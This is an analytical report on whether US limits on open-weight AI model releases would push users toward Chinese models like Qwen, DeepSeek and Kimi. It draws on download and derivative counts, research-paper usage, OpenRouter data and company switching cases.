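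Supporters of restrictions reply that Chinese models will not stay cheap. The House chairmen write that Chinese developers are sustaining heavy losses with state support and have begun to charge. K3's licence already requires any company that sells access to models and has annual revenue above $20 million to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. On this view, a start-up that switches away from Chinese models now avoids a more expensive switch later. The K3 clause is evidence that terms are changing, but it applies to companies that host models, not to most start-ups, and Moonshot cannot change the terms of older models that companies have already downloaded.

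Another reply is that a rule could cover only sensitive work. DoorDash plans to keep its most sensitive work with an American provider and give routine analysis to Chinese models, according to Fortune (2026). A restriction limited to sensitive work would have little effect on such a company. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* argues that sensitive and routine work are unlikely to stay separate, because code that a start-up writes may later end up with a defence contractor.

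A good American alternative would help start-ups more than any other response, and Uren considers it the best idea in the House report. CEPA says Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was reportedly considering ways to encourage American laboratories to release open models. In November, companies could already choose from Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron and Reflection AI's Beam. The House committees nonetheless concluded that no American open model could compete at the price and performance the market demands. Until one can, any rule that removes Chinese models will hurt the companies that use them.

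### Whom the rules could reach

American hosts would be the easiest to regulate. Amazon and Microsoft have legal departments and government contracts, and would comply with an order to stop offering a model. Large firms would probably comply too, even for models on their own servers, because they undergo audits and their employees could report them. Large models would also be easier to restrict than small ones. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and needs expensive hardware, so most firms that want it must use a host. But a start-up can run a small Qwen model on its own equipment, and the government might never find out.

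Derivatives are even harder to trace. The House chairmen point out that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing where it came from. A host could then offer a Chinese model without realising it.

MacCarthy quotes the journalist Tony Peng, who argues that a ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would download the weights anyway. MacCarthy answers that people have to get the weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on rented American servers, and that the law can reach both. He says outlawed models would move to the dark web, where ordinary users would not bother to look. He compares a ban to gun control, which he says reduces harm even though some criminals keep their guns.

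The comparison works for casual misuse but less well for a capable criminal group, which needs only one copy and can duplicate it for free. Even *Test, Standardize, Restrict* concedes that a ban cannot reach copies already downloaded. So a rule covering both countries' models would mainly stop law-abiding firms from switching and do less to stop skilled criminals.

The largest gap in these rules is users abroad. As a hypothetical example, suppose a release restriction leaves 1,000 users without a model, of whom 400 are American firms that use hosts, 100 are American firms with their own machines, and 500 are in other countries. If 30% of each group would turn to a Chinese model, 300 users switch. A perfectly enforced rule for American hosts would prevent 120 of those switches. The other 180 users would still switch, and 150 of them are abroad.

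MacCarthy accepts that American law cannot easily reach these users and sees cooperation with China as the remedy. He argues that the United States would have more leverage if every model had to pass American tests to enter its market. Amodei also thinks that testing must be global to work, and that China might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons because it faces the same danger. *Regulate, Don't Ban* suggests a neutral international agency whose results all governments would accept.

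The American market gives the United States leverage over Chinese developers only to the extent that they earn money there. They earn nothing from free downloads of their weights, but they earn money from their online services and perhaps, under licences like K3's, from large hosts. If Moonshot failed an American test, it would lose some income but could still publish its weights outside the United States. An American developer whose model failed the same test could not publish the weights anywhere, so a university in Brazil could get only the Chinese model.

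## How developers moved between Mistral, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek

Developers who build on open-weight models have switched their preferred model family twice since late 2023. That winter they based most new derivatives on models from Mistral, a French start-up. By August 2024 they preferred Meta's Llama, and by February 2026 Alibaba's Qwen was the base for more than two-thirds of new derivatives. Few people adapted DeepSeek's models, but for part of 2025 those models handled most of the open-model text on OpenRouter, an American service that passes users' requests to many models.

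Developers switched between these families as new models came out, not because of any government rule, and all four families stayed available. Their choices are therefore evidence about whether users adopt the best open model regardless of who made it, as Brookings and Zuckerberg believe, but not about what users do when a law removes a model.

### How Lambert and Brand measured adoption

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) gives the fullest record. Nathan Lambert, who questioned the distillation accusation against Moonshot, started the ATOM Project after a run of strong Chinese releases in the summer of 2025 to campaign for more investment in American open models. A large Chinese lead helps that campaign, but other people who count downloads also find one.

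Lambert and Brand track about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT. They leave out image generators and embedding models, which turn text into numbers for search engines. They assign each model to the United States, China or Europe based on where its developer is headquartered, and they measure adoption in three ways.

The first is downloads from Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. A download is any request for a model's files, whether by a person or a program. Hugging Face supplied monthly figures for six large developers from November 2023 to 10 July 2025, and Lambert and Brand have collected daily totals since then. They used a standard statistical filter to remove abnormal spikes from the older figures but not from the newer ones, so some of the recent growth may come from bursts of automated requests that the filter would have removed.

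The second measure is derivatives. People who upload an adapted model to Hugging Face can tag the model they started from. Lambert and Brand count a derivative if its tag names a model they track and it has more than five downloads, and they exclude copies that only repackage a model to run on a personal computer. Their count misses derivatives that companies keep private. For example, Anysphere built its coding model from Kimi K2.5 but did not publish the result, so it is not counted among the derivatives of Moonshot's models.

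The last measure is inference token share, the share of text that each model processes on a hosting platform. OpenRouter provided monthly totals only for its ten most used open models, so lower-ranked models don't appear in the data.

### The three phases

Mistral led first, with Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. In December 2023 developers made 57% of new derivatives from Mistral's models. Europe's share reached 58% in January 2024, when Qwen's was 1%.

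Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024 and the more popular Llama 3.1 in July. Lambert and Brand attribute the models' success to a permissive licence and a choice of sizes. Llama's share of new derivatives peaked at 44% in August, and its lead in downloads peaked early in 2025.

By then Qwen's long rise in derivatives had already begun, with Alibaba's release of Qwen 2.5 in September 2024. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 followed around the turn of the year, and Qwen3 came out in April 2025, the same month as Meta's Llama 4. In February 2026 Qwen's share of new derivatives was 69%, Llama's was 11% and Europe's was 4%. All Chinese developers together had 70%, which leaves about one percentage point for DeepSeek, Moonshot and the rest, so nearly all new derivatives of Chinese models were based on Qwen.

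Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in late July 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads since November 2023, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones.

Much of the change in these figures came from growth, not from people leaving Llama for Qwen. American models gained 546 million downloads in the year to March 2026, the same year they lost the lead. European models more than doubled their total downloads while their share of new derivatives collapsed. If existing users stay where they are and most newcomers pick Qwen, every other family's share falls.

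The Stochastic Parrot's *Open Weights, Counted* (2026), a later count, supports the same conclusion. It credits each download of an adapted or compressed copy to the developer of the original model. An AI system writes the site's articles, so its figures need more caution than Lambert and Brand's. By its count, Meta's monthly downloads fell from 50.7 million to 40.8 million between September 2025 and September 2026, while the total for all tracked language models rose 2.8-fold. Meta's share fell to 4.6%, and the figures imply it was about 16% a year earlier. Even if Meta had kept all 50.7 million downloads, its share would have fallen to under 6%.

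The record is better evidence about newcomers than about people who switched. That makes it useful for judging a release restriction, which would mainly affect new projects. But the counts don't track individual developers, so they can't show whether someone moved from Llama to Qwen. They also show where a model's maker is based, not where its users are, and some of the newcomers may be Chinese companies that would never have chosen an American model.

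### Hosted users moved faster than builders

On OpenRouter the change was much more abrupt. Llama's token share peaked at 37.4% in January 2025 and was zero by August. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 reached 75.6% of open-model tokens in June 2025, but DeepSeek's share fell to 31.1% by January 2026. By then Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, had 27.2% with MiMo-V2-Flash, released the month before. Chinese models' combined share rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in 14 months.

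The zero for Llama means that none of its models made the monthly top ten, though people may still have been using it. Figures from late 2026 show how much a list of top models can exaggerate a lead. In the last full week of November, the Chinese models on OpenRouter's top list handled 11.9 times as much text as the American ones, according to etnet's *中國AI大模型周調用量環比增近50%，DeepSeek單款模型達100萬億Token創新高* (2026), a Hong Kong news item. A tracker cited in UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia expands lineup* gives Chinese laboratories 75% of tokens and American ones 17% over a fortnight at about the same time, a ratio of a little over four.

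Llama's usage on OpenRouter fell from its peak to zero in seven months. Its share of new derivatives fell from 44% in August 2024 to about a tenth by May 2025. Llama and Google's Gemma each kept about a tenth from then until March 2026, although neither Meta nor Google released many models in that time. At the start of 2026 Llama was still by far the most downloaded Western family, even though Meta no longer updated it, according to *8 plots that explain the state of open models* in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects.

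This difference is consistent with how much work it takes to switch. Someone who sends prompts through OpenRouter can try a new model by changing its name in a line of code, while a team with a derivative has to repeat its training on the new model. The token figures probably overstate how freely hosted users switch, because OpenRouter attracts people who want to compare and change models. A company with a yearly contract at Amazon may switch much less readily.

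Token share also gives a lot of weight to cheap work. UA.News reports that paid token use on OpenRouter grew 44-fold between early January and mid-November 2026, while spending grew only 7.6-fold because the average price fell by 83%. If Chinese models are the cheap ones, their share of spending is smaller than their share of tokens. OpenRouter accounts for only a small part of AI use. The same article cites a Lowy Institute analysis in which American models had 81% of AI app downloads in the third quarter of 2026. Most of those apps run closed models, which are one option for anyone who loses access to an open one.

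### Did users follow quality?

Lambert writes in Interconnects that Chinese open models are popular primarily because they are the smartest available, and he treats licences, model sizes, documentation and contact with developers as secondary. He and Brand argue that a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in adoption, because people who want an open model pick the best one by default.

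Lambert and Brand compare the quality of open models using two public rankings. On Arena, people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Artificial Analysis combines scores from standard tests. For each region, they plot only the best open model at each date. Chinese open models passed American ones on Arena in December 2024, when DeepSeek released V3, and have led since. They passed American models on Artificial Analysis at about the same time.

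Chinese models probably took the lead in monthly downloads by spring 2025, a few months after they took the lead in quality. They took the lead in total downloads since 2023 about eight months after the lead in quality, but a total keeps favouring the old leader for a while after users change their habits. American models were ahead by 80 million total downloads at the start of March 2025 and behind by 23 million at the end of July, so Chinese models gained an average of about 20 million more downloads per month than American ones.

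The derivatives fit the theory less well. Qwen's rise began with Qwen 2.5 in September 2024, three months before any Chinese model led on Arena. Lambert and Brand write at one point that Qwen had become the main choice of base by June 2024, but they later explain that month's spike as mostly spam uploads that got past their filter, so September is the safer date. DeepSeek took the quality lead in December, but most of the new derivatives went to Qwen.

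One explanation is model size. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about 75% of the downloads Lambert and Brand track, and those with 7 to 9 billion account for a third. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters, far too many for most people to run or retrain. Someone with one graphics card wants the best model that fits on it, and Alibaba offers many that do. Its Qwen3 family has 66 models, and six of the small ones drew as many downloads in February 2026 as all the models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Qwen has 44% of downloads of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, while DeepSeek has 47% of downloads of models with more than 250 billion.

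Quality could still explain this. Qwen 2.5 may already have been the best small model in the autumn of 2024, in which case its users were choosing the best model of the size they wanted. Lambert and Brand don't publish quality scores by size, so their data can't show whether it was.

Licences seem a weaker explanation for Qwen's first gains, since Lambert and Brand describe Llama 3's licence as permissive too. Licences may explain more of the later gains. In August 2026 Hugging Face looked at 178 Chinese models with more than 20 billion parameters. Four-fifths had an Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, both of which allow commercial use, and none was limited to non-commercial use, according to *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), a China Daily article republished by CCPIT, a Chinese trade body.

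Frequent releases probably helped too. Hugging Face (2026) says in its spring review of the platform that interest in a new open model lasts about six weeks on average. It adds that developers who stop improving their models tend to lose share quickly, and that DeepSeek stayed competitive by following V3 with R1 and V3.2. If that is right, American developers could lose users under a rule that delayed their releases, even if their models were just as good when they appeared.

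New models of similar quality can also have very different receptions. To compare them, Lambert and Brand divide a model's downloads by those of the tenth most downloaded model of similar size at the same age:

> relative adoption = downloads of the model after *t* days ÷ downloads of the tenth-ranked model in its size class after *t* days

A score above 1 puts a model in the top ten for its size. DeepSeek's V3.2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7, both released around the end of 2025, scored below 0.7 throughout their first 90 days. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which Interconnects places slightly behind the best Chinese model of its time, scored about 20 after six months. Quality alone would not have predicted this gap. Users' familiarity with the developer or how easily a model fits on common hardware may matter.

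The evidence suggests that quality matters a great deal, but that other factors matter too much for any simple rule to hold. Lambert and Brand's record contains only two changes of leader. Each time, the new leader offered a recent model, a choice of sizes and good performance together, so it is impossible to tell from the record how many users each would have attracted alone.

### Why other counts give different numbers

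Hugging Face finds a smaller Chinese lead than Lambert and Brand's totals imply. Its spring review gives Chinese models 41% of downloads over the previous year, and daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* adds that the American share was 36.5%. Lambert and Brand's totals for nearly the same twelve months imply that Chinese models had about 62% of new downloads and American ones about 32%.

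The main reason is that Hugging Face counts every kind of model, including image generators, search tools and models made by individuals unaffiliated with a company. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, an academic study of the platform, covers 851,000 models of all kinds from June 2020 to August 2025. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reports the study's shares for popular new models as 44.2% for China, 27.9% for the United States and 13.9% for individual users. Lambert and Brand's narrower list is more useful to a policymaker concerned with chatbots and coding assistants.

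Models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads ever made on Hugging Face, and those above 100 billion for 1%, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a machine-drafted summary of the platform's August report. Programs downloaded all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small embedding model from 2022 or earlier that matches similar texts, 1.55 billion times in seven months, which is three-quarters of the downloads Hugging Face records for the entire Qwen family in 2026.

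Many of these requests are automated. For example, software tests often download a small model again when programmers change their code. Diario TI's *Qwen supera 3.000 millones de descargas* notes that Hugging Face doesn't remove such repeats and that some file formats may count twice. *Chinese developers account for over 45% of top open-model public downloads* (Praas, Balland and Ríos, 2025) adds that some people may download a model repeatedly to improve its ranking. Larger models such as DeepSeek-R1 do much better in the academic study's figures that count each user once. So the raw counts probably exaggerate Qwen's lead over DeepSeek, because Qwen's strength is in small models. It is less clear whether they exaggerate the Chinese lead over the United States, since Meta and Google publish popular small models too.

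Download counts can also understate use. A bank that downloads Llama once and uses it for three years counts as one download, as does a host that serves a million customers from its own copy. Similarly, the House committees warned that OpenRouter's data could badly understate American use of Chinese models, because it leaves out firms that run models on their own machines.

Published download counts differ widely even for the same model family. Praas and colleagues found more than 500 million downloads in 2025 for Llama 3.1 and 3.2 alone, while Lambert and Brand counted 476 million for all Llama models between November 2023 and March 2026. Lambert and Brand filtered out spikes in downloads, which may explain part of the gap. The figures for Qwen vary even more.

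| Who counted | What the count covers | Qwen downloads | Qwen derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert and Brand | Language models on Hugging Face, November 2023 to March 2026 | 942 million | 69% of new ones in February 2026 |
| Hugging Face's August report, in CCPIT | Qwen models on Hugging Face, with downloads for 2026 only | 2.045 billion | 151,448 |
| Alibaba's statement, in CCPIT | Qwen models on all platforms | More than 3 billion | More than 300,000 |

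Alibaba also runs a sharing platform, ModelScope, whose total is 50% larger than Hugging Face's. TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model, by a smaller margin* points out that the figure of 3 billion downloads came from a company email, not from the Hugging Face report that news stories cited beside it. The period the figure covers is also unclear. CCPIT calls it a cumulative total, while Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, says Qwen reached it in six months.

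The same developer ranks first in every version of the count. On Hugging Face's figures for 2026, Google had 418 million downloads and Meta 227 million. Qwen also had 2.6 times as many derivatives as all of Meta's models. Developers added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day through the first seven months of the year, according to the August report as quoted by Constellation Research, so the growth did not depend on a few launches. By the end of November the total had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news account of the platform's autumn review.

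The number of derivatives depends on what is included, however. The spring review counted more than 113,000 for Qwen, but over 200,000 when it included every model with a Qwen tag, which is about the number Just Security uses in its argument for open releases. Many derivatives are also just compressed copies. The AI Wire mentions 28,531 conversions of Qwen models into a format for personal computers, which Lambert and Brand would leave out. The large totals include both conversions and retrained models, although converting a file takes a few minutes and can easily be repeated with a different model, while retraining takes a company more work.

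The AI Wire reports that most American open models above 100 billion parameters released in 2026 started from Chinese ones. These models are American if classified by their maker's headquarters, and a user who switches to one from Llama still has an American supplier. But that supplier would depend on China for the next version of its base model.

### From market shares to a diversion ratio

Economists who know only the market shares of competing products sometimes make the crude assumption that when one disappears, its users switch to the others in proportion to the others' shares. In February 2026 the shares of new derivatives were 70% for China, 4% for Europe and therefore about 26% for the United States. If every American open model had vanished that month, the estimate under this assumption would be that about 95% (70 ÷ 74) of the displaced developers would move to Chinese models.

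The estimate is almost certainly too high. It leaves out closed models, and some developers would pay for one or give up their project. Older American models would also stay available, and developers were still downloading Llama 3.1 and 3.2 heavily in 2025, the year after Meta released them.

The method also assumes that people who choose American models have the same tastes as everyone else. By February 2026 Qwen had been free, popular and widely praised for more than a year, but a quarter of new derivatives still started from an American model. Some of those developers may have already invested work in Llama. Others may have had a customer or an employer who would not accept a Chinese model, and they would be the least likely to choose Qwen if the American option disappeared. Hugging Face also finds that people tend to use models from their own region, partly because those models handle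 their languages better.

A restriction's effect on future users is harder to measure. Suppose it blocked the release of an American model clearly better than Qwen. Many of the people the model would have attracted already use Qwen and would keep using it. People would then use Chinese models more than they would have without the restriction, even though nobody had switched to one. Download counts could not detect this effect, because they don't record models that were never released.

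## Who adopted Chinese models, and who would switch to them

Scientific papers are better evidence of who chose a model than download counts, which cannot show this. Researchers usually name the models they used and the institutions they work for. Their papers show that Chinese models have spread well beyond China, although researchers with links to China account for most of the growth in the use of open-weight models.

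Evidence about companies is patchier. Many American firms have started using Chinese models, but in most of the cases reporters have described, the firm had been paying for a closed American model. The substitution claim is instead about users of American open-weight models.

### Which models scientists use

*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched the full text of 21 million scientific articles for the names of language models. A match doesn't prove that the researchers used the model. "Solar" is the name of a language model but usually refers to the sun, and many papers mention a model only to describe someone else's research.

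Dunivin therefore began with a dictionary covering 98 model families and collected every passage that might mention one. A language model labelled samples of these passages, and Dunivin used the labels to train smaller programs that sorted the rest. One program checked whether an ambiguous name really referred to a language model. Another checked whether the authors had used the model themselves, for example by testing it, rather than describing someone else's test. The last removed statements disclosing that a tool such as ChatGPT helped write the paper. That left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026. The program that detected use matched the labels 89% of the time, so the counts contain some errors.

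About 60% of these papers use models from two or more families. Many of them compare models, and researchers include popular models in comparisons whether or not they would choose them for other work. Qwen appears in 62.1% of the multi-family papers from the first half of 2026, almost as many as OpenAI's GPT.

The other 40% of papers use a single model family. Someone who needs a model to sort medical records, for example, picks one that suits the task and budget. Dunivin considers these papers better evidence of what researchers choose, but calls the distinction crude.

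Among papers that used only one model family, 80.9% used GPT in 2023. By the first half of 2026, GPT's share had fallen to 44.2%, and Qwen had 22.0%. Llama peaked at 12.0% in 2025 and then fell to 8.6%. Open-weight models together reached 44.0%, still less than closed models. About three-fifths of the papers that used open-weight models used Chinese ones.

### Researchers with and without links to China

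Dunivin could identify a country for the first or last author of 48,129 single-family papers. In 28.9% of these papers, at least one of the two worked at a Chinese institution. Another 11.5% had a first or last author with a Chinese name but no Chinese institution. Dunivin treats names only as a rough sign of a possible connection, since a name does not establish nationality. The remaining 59.6% had neither.

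In this sample, the share of papers using an open-weight model rose from 12.8% in 2023 to 35.8% in the first half of 2026. To find out how much each group contributed, Dunivin used the formula

> group's contribution = average share of papers × change in open-weight use + average open-weight use × change in share of papers.

The first part measures how far the group itself turned to open models, and the second measures the effect of changes in the group's share of the sample. The two groups with links to China make up only 38.9% of the sample but contributed 13.9 of the 23.1 percentage points of growth, or 60.2%. Almost all the growth came from changes within the groups.

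Dunivin also estimated how likely each group was to choose each type of model, adjusting for publication date and research field. Adjusting for field matters because Chinese researchers more often work in fields that favour open models.

| Authors | Chinese open-weight, 2023 | Chinese open-weight, 2026 | Other open-weight, 2026 | Closed, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At a Chinese institution | 2.2% | 37.1% | 15.0% | 47.9% |
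| No link to China | 0.3% | 9.2% | 18.5% | 72.3% |

Researchers in China use Llama and other non-Chinese open models slightly less than researchers elsewhere do. Dunivin concludes from this that they are choosing Chinese models in particular, rather than open models in general, but cannot tell whether the reason is price, language, access or performance.

Among researchers with no link to China, the share of papers using Chinese models rose from almost nothing to about one in eleven. These researchers still used other open models twice as often. Qwen had not become their default, although its share of new derivatives would suggest that it had.

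Missing data makes the comparison less certain. Dunivin could find a country for only 39.5% of the Qwen papers from 2026, so the sample underestimates Qwen's use. Countries were missing more often for authors with Chinese names that year, so many of the papers without a country probably come from Chinese researchers. But countries were also missing more often for open-weight papers by other authors, so the 9.2% figure may be too low too.

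### A diversion ratio for scientists

Dunivin's figures allow a rough estimate of the diversion ratio for researchers without a link to China. In 2026, 9.2% of their papers used a Chinese open model, 18.5% used another open model and 72.3% used a closed one. Suppose the other open models vanished and their users spread across the remaining options in proportion to current use. The share going to Chinese models would be

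> 9.2 ÷ (9.2 + 72.3) = 9.2 ÷ 81.5 ≈ 11%.

The other 89% would go to closed models such as GPT. This estimate assumes that someone who chose Llama is as willing to use a closed model as anyone else, which is unlikely. A scientist with a copy of the weights, for example, can repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, calls open models "a lifeline for academic research."

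If all the displaced researchers insisted on open weights, nearly all of them would have to use Chinese models. If half insisted and the rest chose among the remaining models in proportion to current popularity, about 56% would use Chinese models (0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 11%). Each additional tenth of users who need open weights adds about nine percentage points. The result therefore depends far more on how many users need open weights than on the current popularity of Chinese models, and Dunivin's data do not show how many do.

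These estimates also remove more models than an American rule would, because the "other open" group includes European models such as Mistral's. Among all single-family papers from 2026 that used a non-Chinese open model, about 64% used one from Meta, Google or OpenAI, and about 4% used one from Mistral. The rest used smaller families, some of which may also be American.

If the same split applies to researchers without a link to China, and only the Meta, Google and OpenAI models disappear, about 58% of those who insist on open weights would move to Chinese models. If half insist, the ratio would be about 34%. Researchers could also keep using older American weights, which would lower the ratio further.

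The proportional method gives about 32% when applied to all single-family papers from 2026, including those by researchers in China. That is almost three times the estimate for researchers without a link to China. The earlier 95% estimate, based on shares of new derivatives, is higher still because it assumes that everyone needs weights.

Scientists are not typical users. More than half of the single-family papers are in computer science, where people know how to run a model themselves. Companies also have to consider customers, regulators and the cost of processing millions of requests, and they have less reason than scientists to keep an old model. The no-link group covers the whole world outside China, so it does not show how Americans in particular would respond.

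### Switching and new use on OpenRouter

Economists have looked for diversion by checking whether use of existing models falls when a new one comes out. Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* (2025) studied three releases using daily figures for 249 models on OpenRouter from January to April 2025.

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet quickly took users from its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while use of DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 didn't visibly change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash became more popular than any of the cheap, fast models Fradkin compared it with, including two versions of Llama, but their use didn't fall when it arrived. Gemini 2.5 Pro also grew without an obvious drop elsewhere, although Google was offering it free with a limit on use. Fradkin concludes that some models replace older ones and others mainly expand the market.

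A release restriction would prevent a new model from arriving. If a new Llama would have attracted mostly users of an older Llama, as Claude 3.7 drew mostly users of older Claude models, those people would probably stay with the older Llama. If it would have created new uses, as Gemini 2.0 Flash seems to have done, some of those uses would not happen. Chinese models would not gain users in either case, at least at first.

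The evidence for this is limited. All three releases were closed American models, and people who build on open weights may behave differently. OpenRouter also grew from about 50 billion tokens a day to more than 250 billion during the study, so a model could lose users to a newcomer while gaining enough others to hide the loss. Fradkin assumes that a release does not bring people to OpenRouter or drive them away, but warns that this may not hold.

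Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, later examined more releases and added data from companies using Microsoft's Azure cloud service. New models again drew users unevenly. They also found that more than half of firms used only one model in a given month, and most of the others gave more than 90% of their work to a single model. Most firms that lost their main model would therefore have to move nearly all their work, and might have little experience with the alternatives.

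Apps use a wider variety of models. Fradkin found that the coding tools Cline and Roo Code used Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek side by side. This could be because each app's many users prefer different models.

Low prices may not be enough to draw users to Chinese models. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar test scores. Yet open models' share of OpenRouter's tokens was only about a quarter at the start of 2025, and after rising to 45% by August it fell back to a quarter by December. A separate study of OpenRouter by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue found that closed models earned 96% of the revenue, as Nagle reports in the Linux Foundation's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*.

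Demirer and colleagues suggest that the test scores may miss differences in quality, or that buyers may distrust open models because of privacy, weaker brands or poorer support. Either explanation would make users who lost an American open model more likely to switch to a closed service than you would expect from prices alone. Buyers do respond to price when different hosts offer the same model. In that case, a 10% price cut raises use by a little more than 10%.

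Across different models, the link between price and use is much weaker. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. But this comparison does not control for quality, and cheap models are often less capable, which would hide some of the effect of price.

These studies mostly describe 2025, and buyers on OpenRouter have since moved toward cheaper models. *The AI 'death zone' is here* (Minevich, 2026) reports that Chinese models had more than 60% of the platform's traffic by August 2026. Much of the increase was new use. *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, by the market research firm Sacra, reports that total volume nearly tripled between March and June, and that Chinese models had just over half of it by June.

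This can't all be switching, because use of other countries' models grew even though their share fell. Even if those models had handled every token in March, 100 units in all, they would have handled nearly half of almost 300 units by June, which is well above 100. Some individual firms did switch, but a platform total cannot show how many.

### What American companies switched from

Chinese models received 4.5% of American companies' OpenRouter tokens in the first half of 2025. Their share has been at least 30% every week since early February 2026 and reached 46% in one week, according to a CNBC investigation that Park summarises for the news site Forkast. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* reports a higher figure from Bloomberg, about 60%. Both estimates show a large increase among American users, so Chinese companies using OpenRouter cannot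 explain it.

Companies that switch to Chinese models usually do so to cut costs. MarketScale, citing CNBC, reports that Lindy, a start-up that makes AI assistants, moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek in June 2026 and expected to save millions of dollars within months. WNYC's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* reports that many start-ups use hosts that keep their data in the United States, which removes one objection to using a Chinese model.

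Larger companies have moved particular jobs to Chinese models. Thomson Reuters adapted Qwen to review documents, which it previously did with Claude. Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, built a model on Kimi K3 after years of customising closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google (Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*). Uber has moved some tasks to open models, though The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* doesn't identify their countries of origin. The most expensive open model Uber tested cost $0.30 per code review, compared with $0.50 for the cheapest leading closed model.

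Lindy, Thomson Reuters and Harvey all left closed American models for Chinese ones while American open models were available. A rule against new American open-weight releases would not have taken away anything they were using. Their choices suggest that some American firms are willing to use Chinese developers' models, even for legal work. They also show that firms treat closed services and Chinese open models as alternatives for the same work, so someone who lost an American open model could plausibly choose either.

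The strongest evidence that restrictions would push many users to Chinese models comes from companies that need open weights for coding tools. Sourcegraph, which makes software for searching and writing code, found that every competitive open coding model it tested traced back to a Chinese laboratory. *From Code Search to AI Agents* (2026), published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), reports this finding and blames fear of regulation for the lack of American models. It offers the tests as evidence, but they can't show why American companies released so few.

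Anysphere also had an American option when it built its Cursor coding model on Kimi K2.5. The investor Tunguz notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss was eight months old at the time and Kimi K2.5 was eight weeks old. He calculates that the leading American open models were eight months old on average, compared with seven weeks for Chinese ones. Anysphere chose Kimi when no rule was delaying American releases, but if companies like it want a recent base, such a rule would make Chinese models more attractive to them.

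Spending records suggest a smaller shift than OpenRouter's data does. Ramp, a business payments company, tracks its customers' AI spending. Nolan reports that in July 2026, 6.1% of the businesses that bought AI paid for a platform that serves open models, up from 4.5% in January. Anthropic had 43.5% of businesses and OpenAI had 39.7%, and Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, saw no sign that open models had reduced spending on either.

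The difference comes mainly from what each source counts. Heavy users count for more in OpenRouter's figures, while Ramp counts each business once. Ramp's figure covers American as well as Chinese open models, and it misses firms that run free open-weight models on their own machines.

In Ramp's data, Fable 5, Anthropic's most advanced model, accounted for only 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic. Kharazian concludes that businesses will not pay extra for the best model when a cheaper one is good enough. If so, many firms that lost access to a new American open model could make do with an older one, and those that care most about price would consider Chinese models with or without US restrictions.

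### The claim that 80% of start-ups use Chinese models

The widely repeated claim that 80% of American AI start-ups build on Chinese models comes from Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. He was giving The Economist his impression of start-ups that seek money from his firm, not reporting a survey. Interconnects' *On China's open source AI trajectory* quotes him as saying "I'd say 80% chance [they are] using a Chinese open-source model."

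He later clarified that the 80% applied only to applicants that used open models, which were 20% to 30% of the total, according to CIW's *US startups adopt Chinese AI models for performance and cost gains*. That makes the share of all applicants using Chinese models

> 80% × 20% to 80% × 30%, or 16% to 24%.

The original quotation spread further than the clarification. In Interconnects, Nathan Lambert cites the 80% to support the statement that most American start-ups begin with Chinese models. Gradient Flow's *80% of AI Startups Are Built on Chinese Models* applies it to all new AI start-ups, which makes Chinese models seem three to five times as common as Casado's corrected figures imply.

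The corrected figures also suggest that a restriction would have displaced few start-ups at the time. Out of 1,000 applicants, 200 to 300 would have used open models. Of those, 160 to 240 would have used Chinese models, and only 40 to 60 would have used American, European or other ones. If all 40 to 60 had moved to Chinese models, the number of applicants using them would have grown by a quarter.

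The share of start-ups using open models may have risen since then. In a survey that start-ups cited in their July 2026 letter to Trump, it was nearly half, though the founders surveyed may differ from those who pitch to Andreessen Horowitz.

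## What happened when American models were withdrawn, blocked or added

Since April 2025, Meta has not released a successor to a popular open-weight family, Anthropic has suspended a closed model on government orders, and OpenAI and Nvidia have published open-weight models that people downloaded millions of times. Each of these events changed which American models people could use, so although none was a release restriction, they are the closest thing to a test of how users would respond to one.

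### Meta's sixteen months without a new Llama

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 and did not publish its next major open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, until August 2026. In between, it turned to closed models, according to Mint's *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model*. This put Llama users in roughly the position that a release restriction would. They could keep the old weights, but anyone who wanted a newer Meta model had to use a hosted one, such as Muse Spark.

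Llama's decline on OpenRouter, described earlier, began before the gap in Meta's releases. Its token share peaked three months before Llama 4 came out, and Lambert and Brand date the collapse to the months after that release. Users of hosted models seem to have left because they preferred others to the new Llama, not because Meta had stopped publishing.

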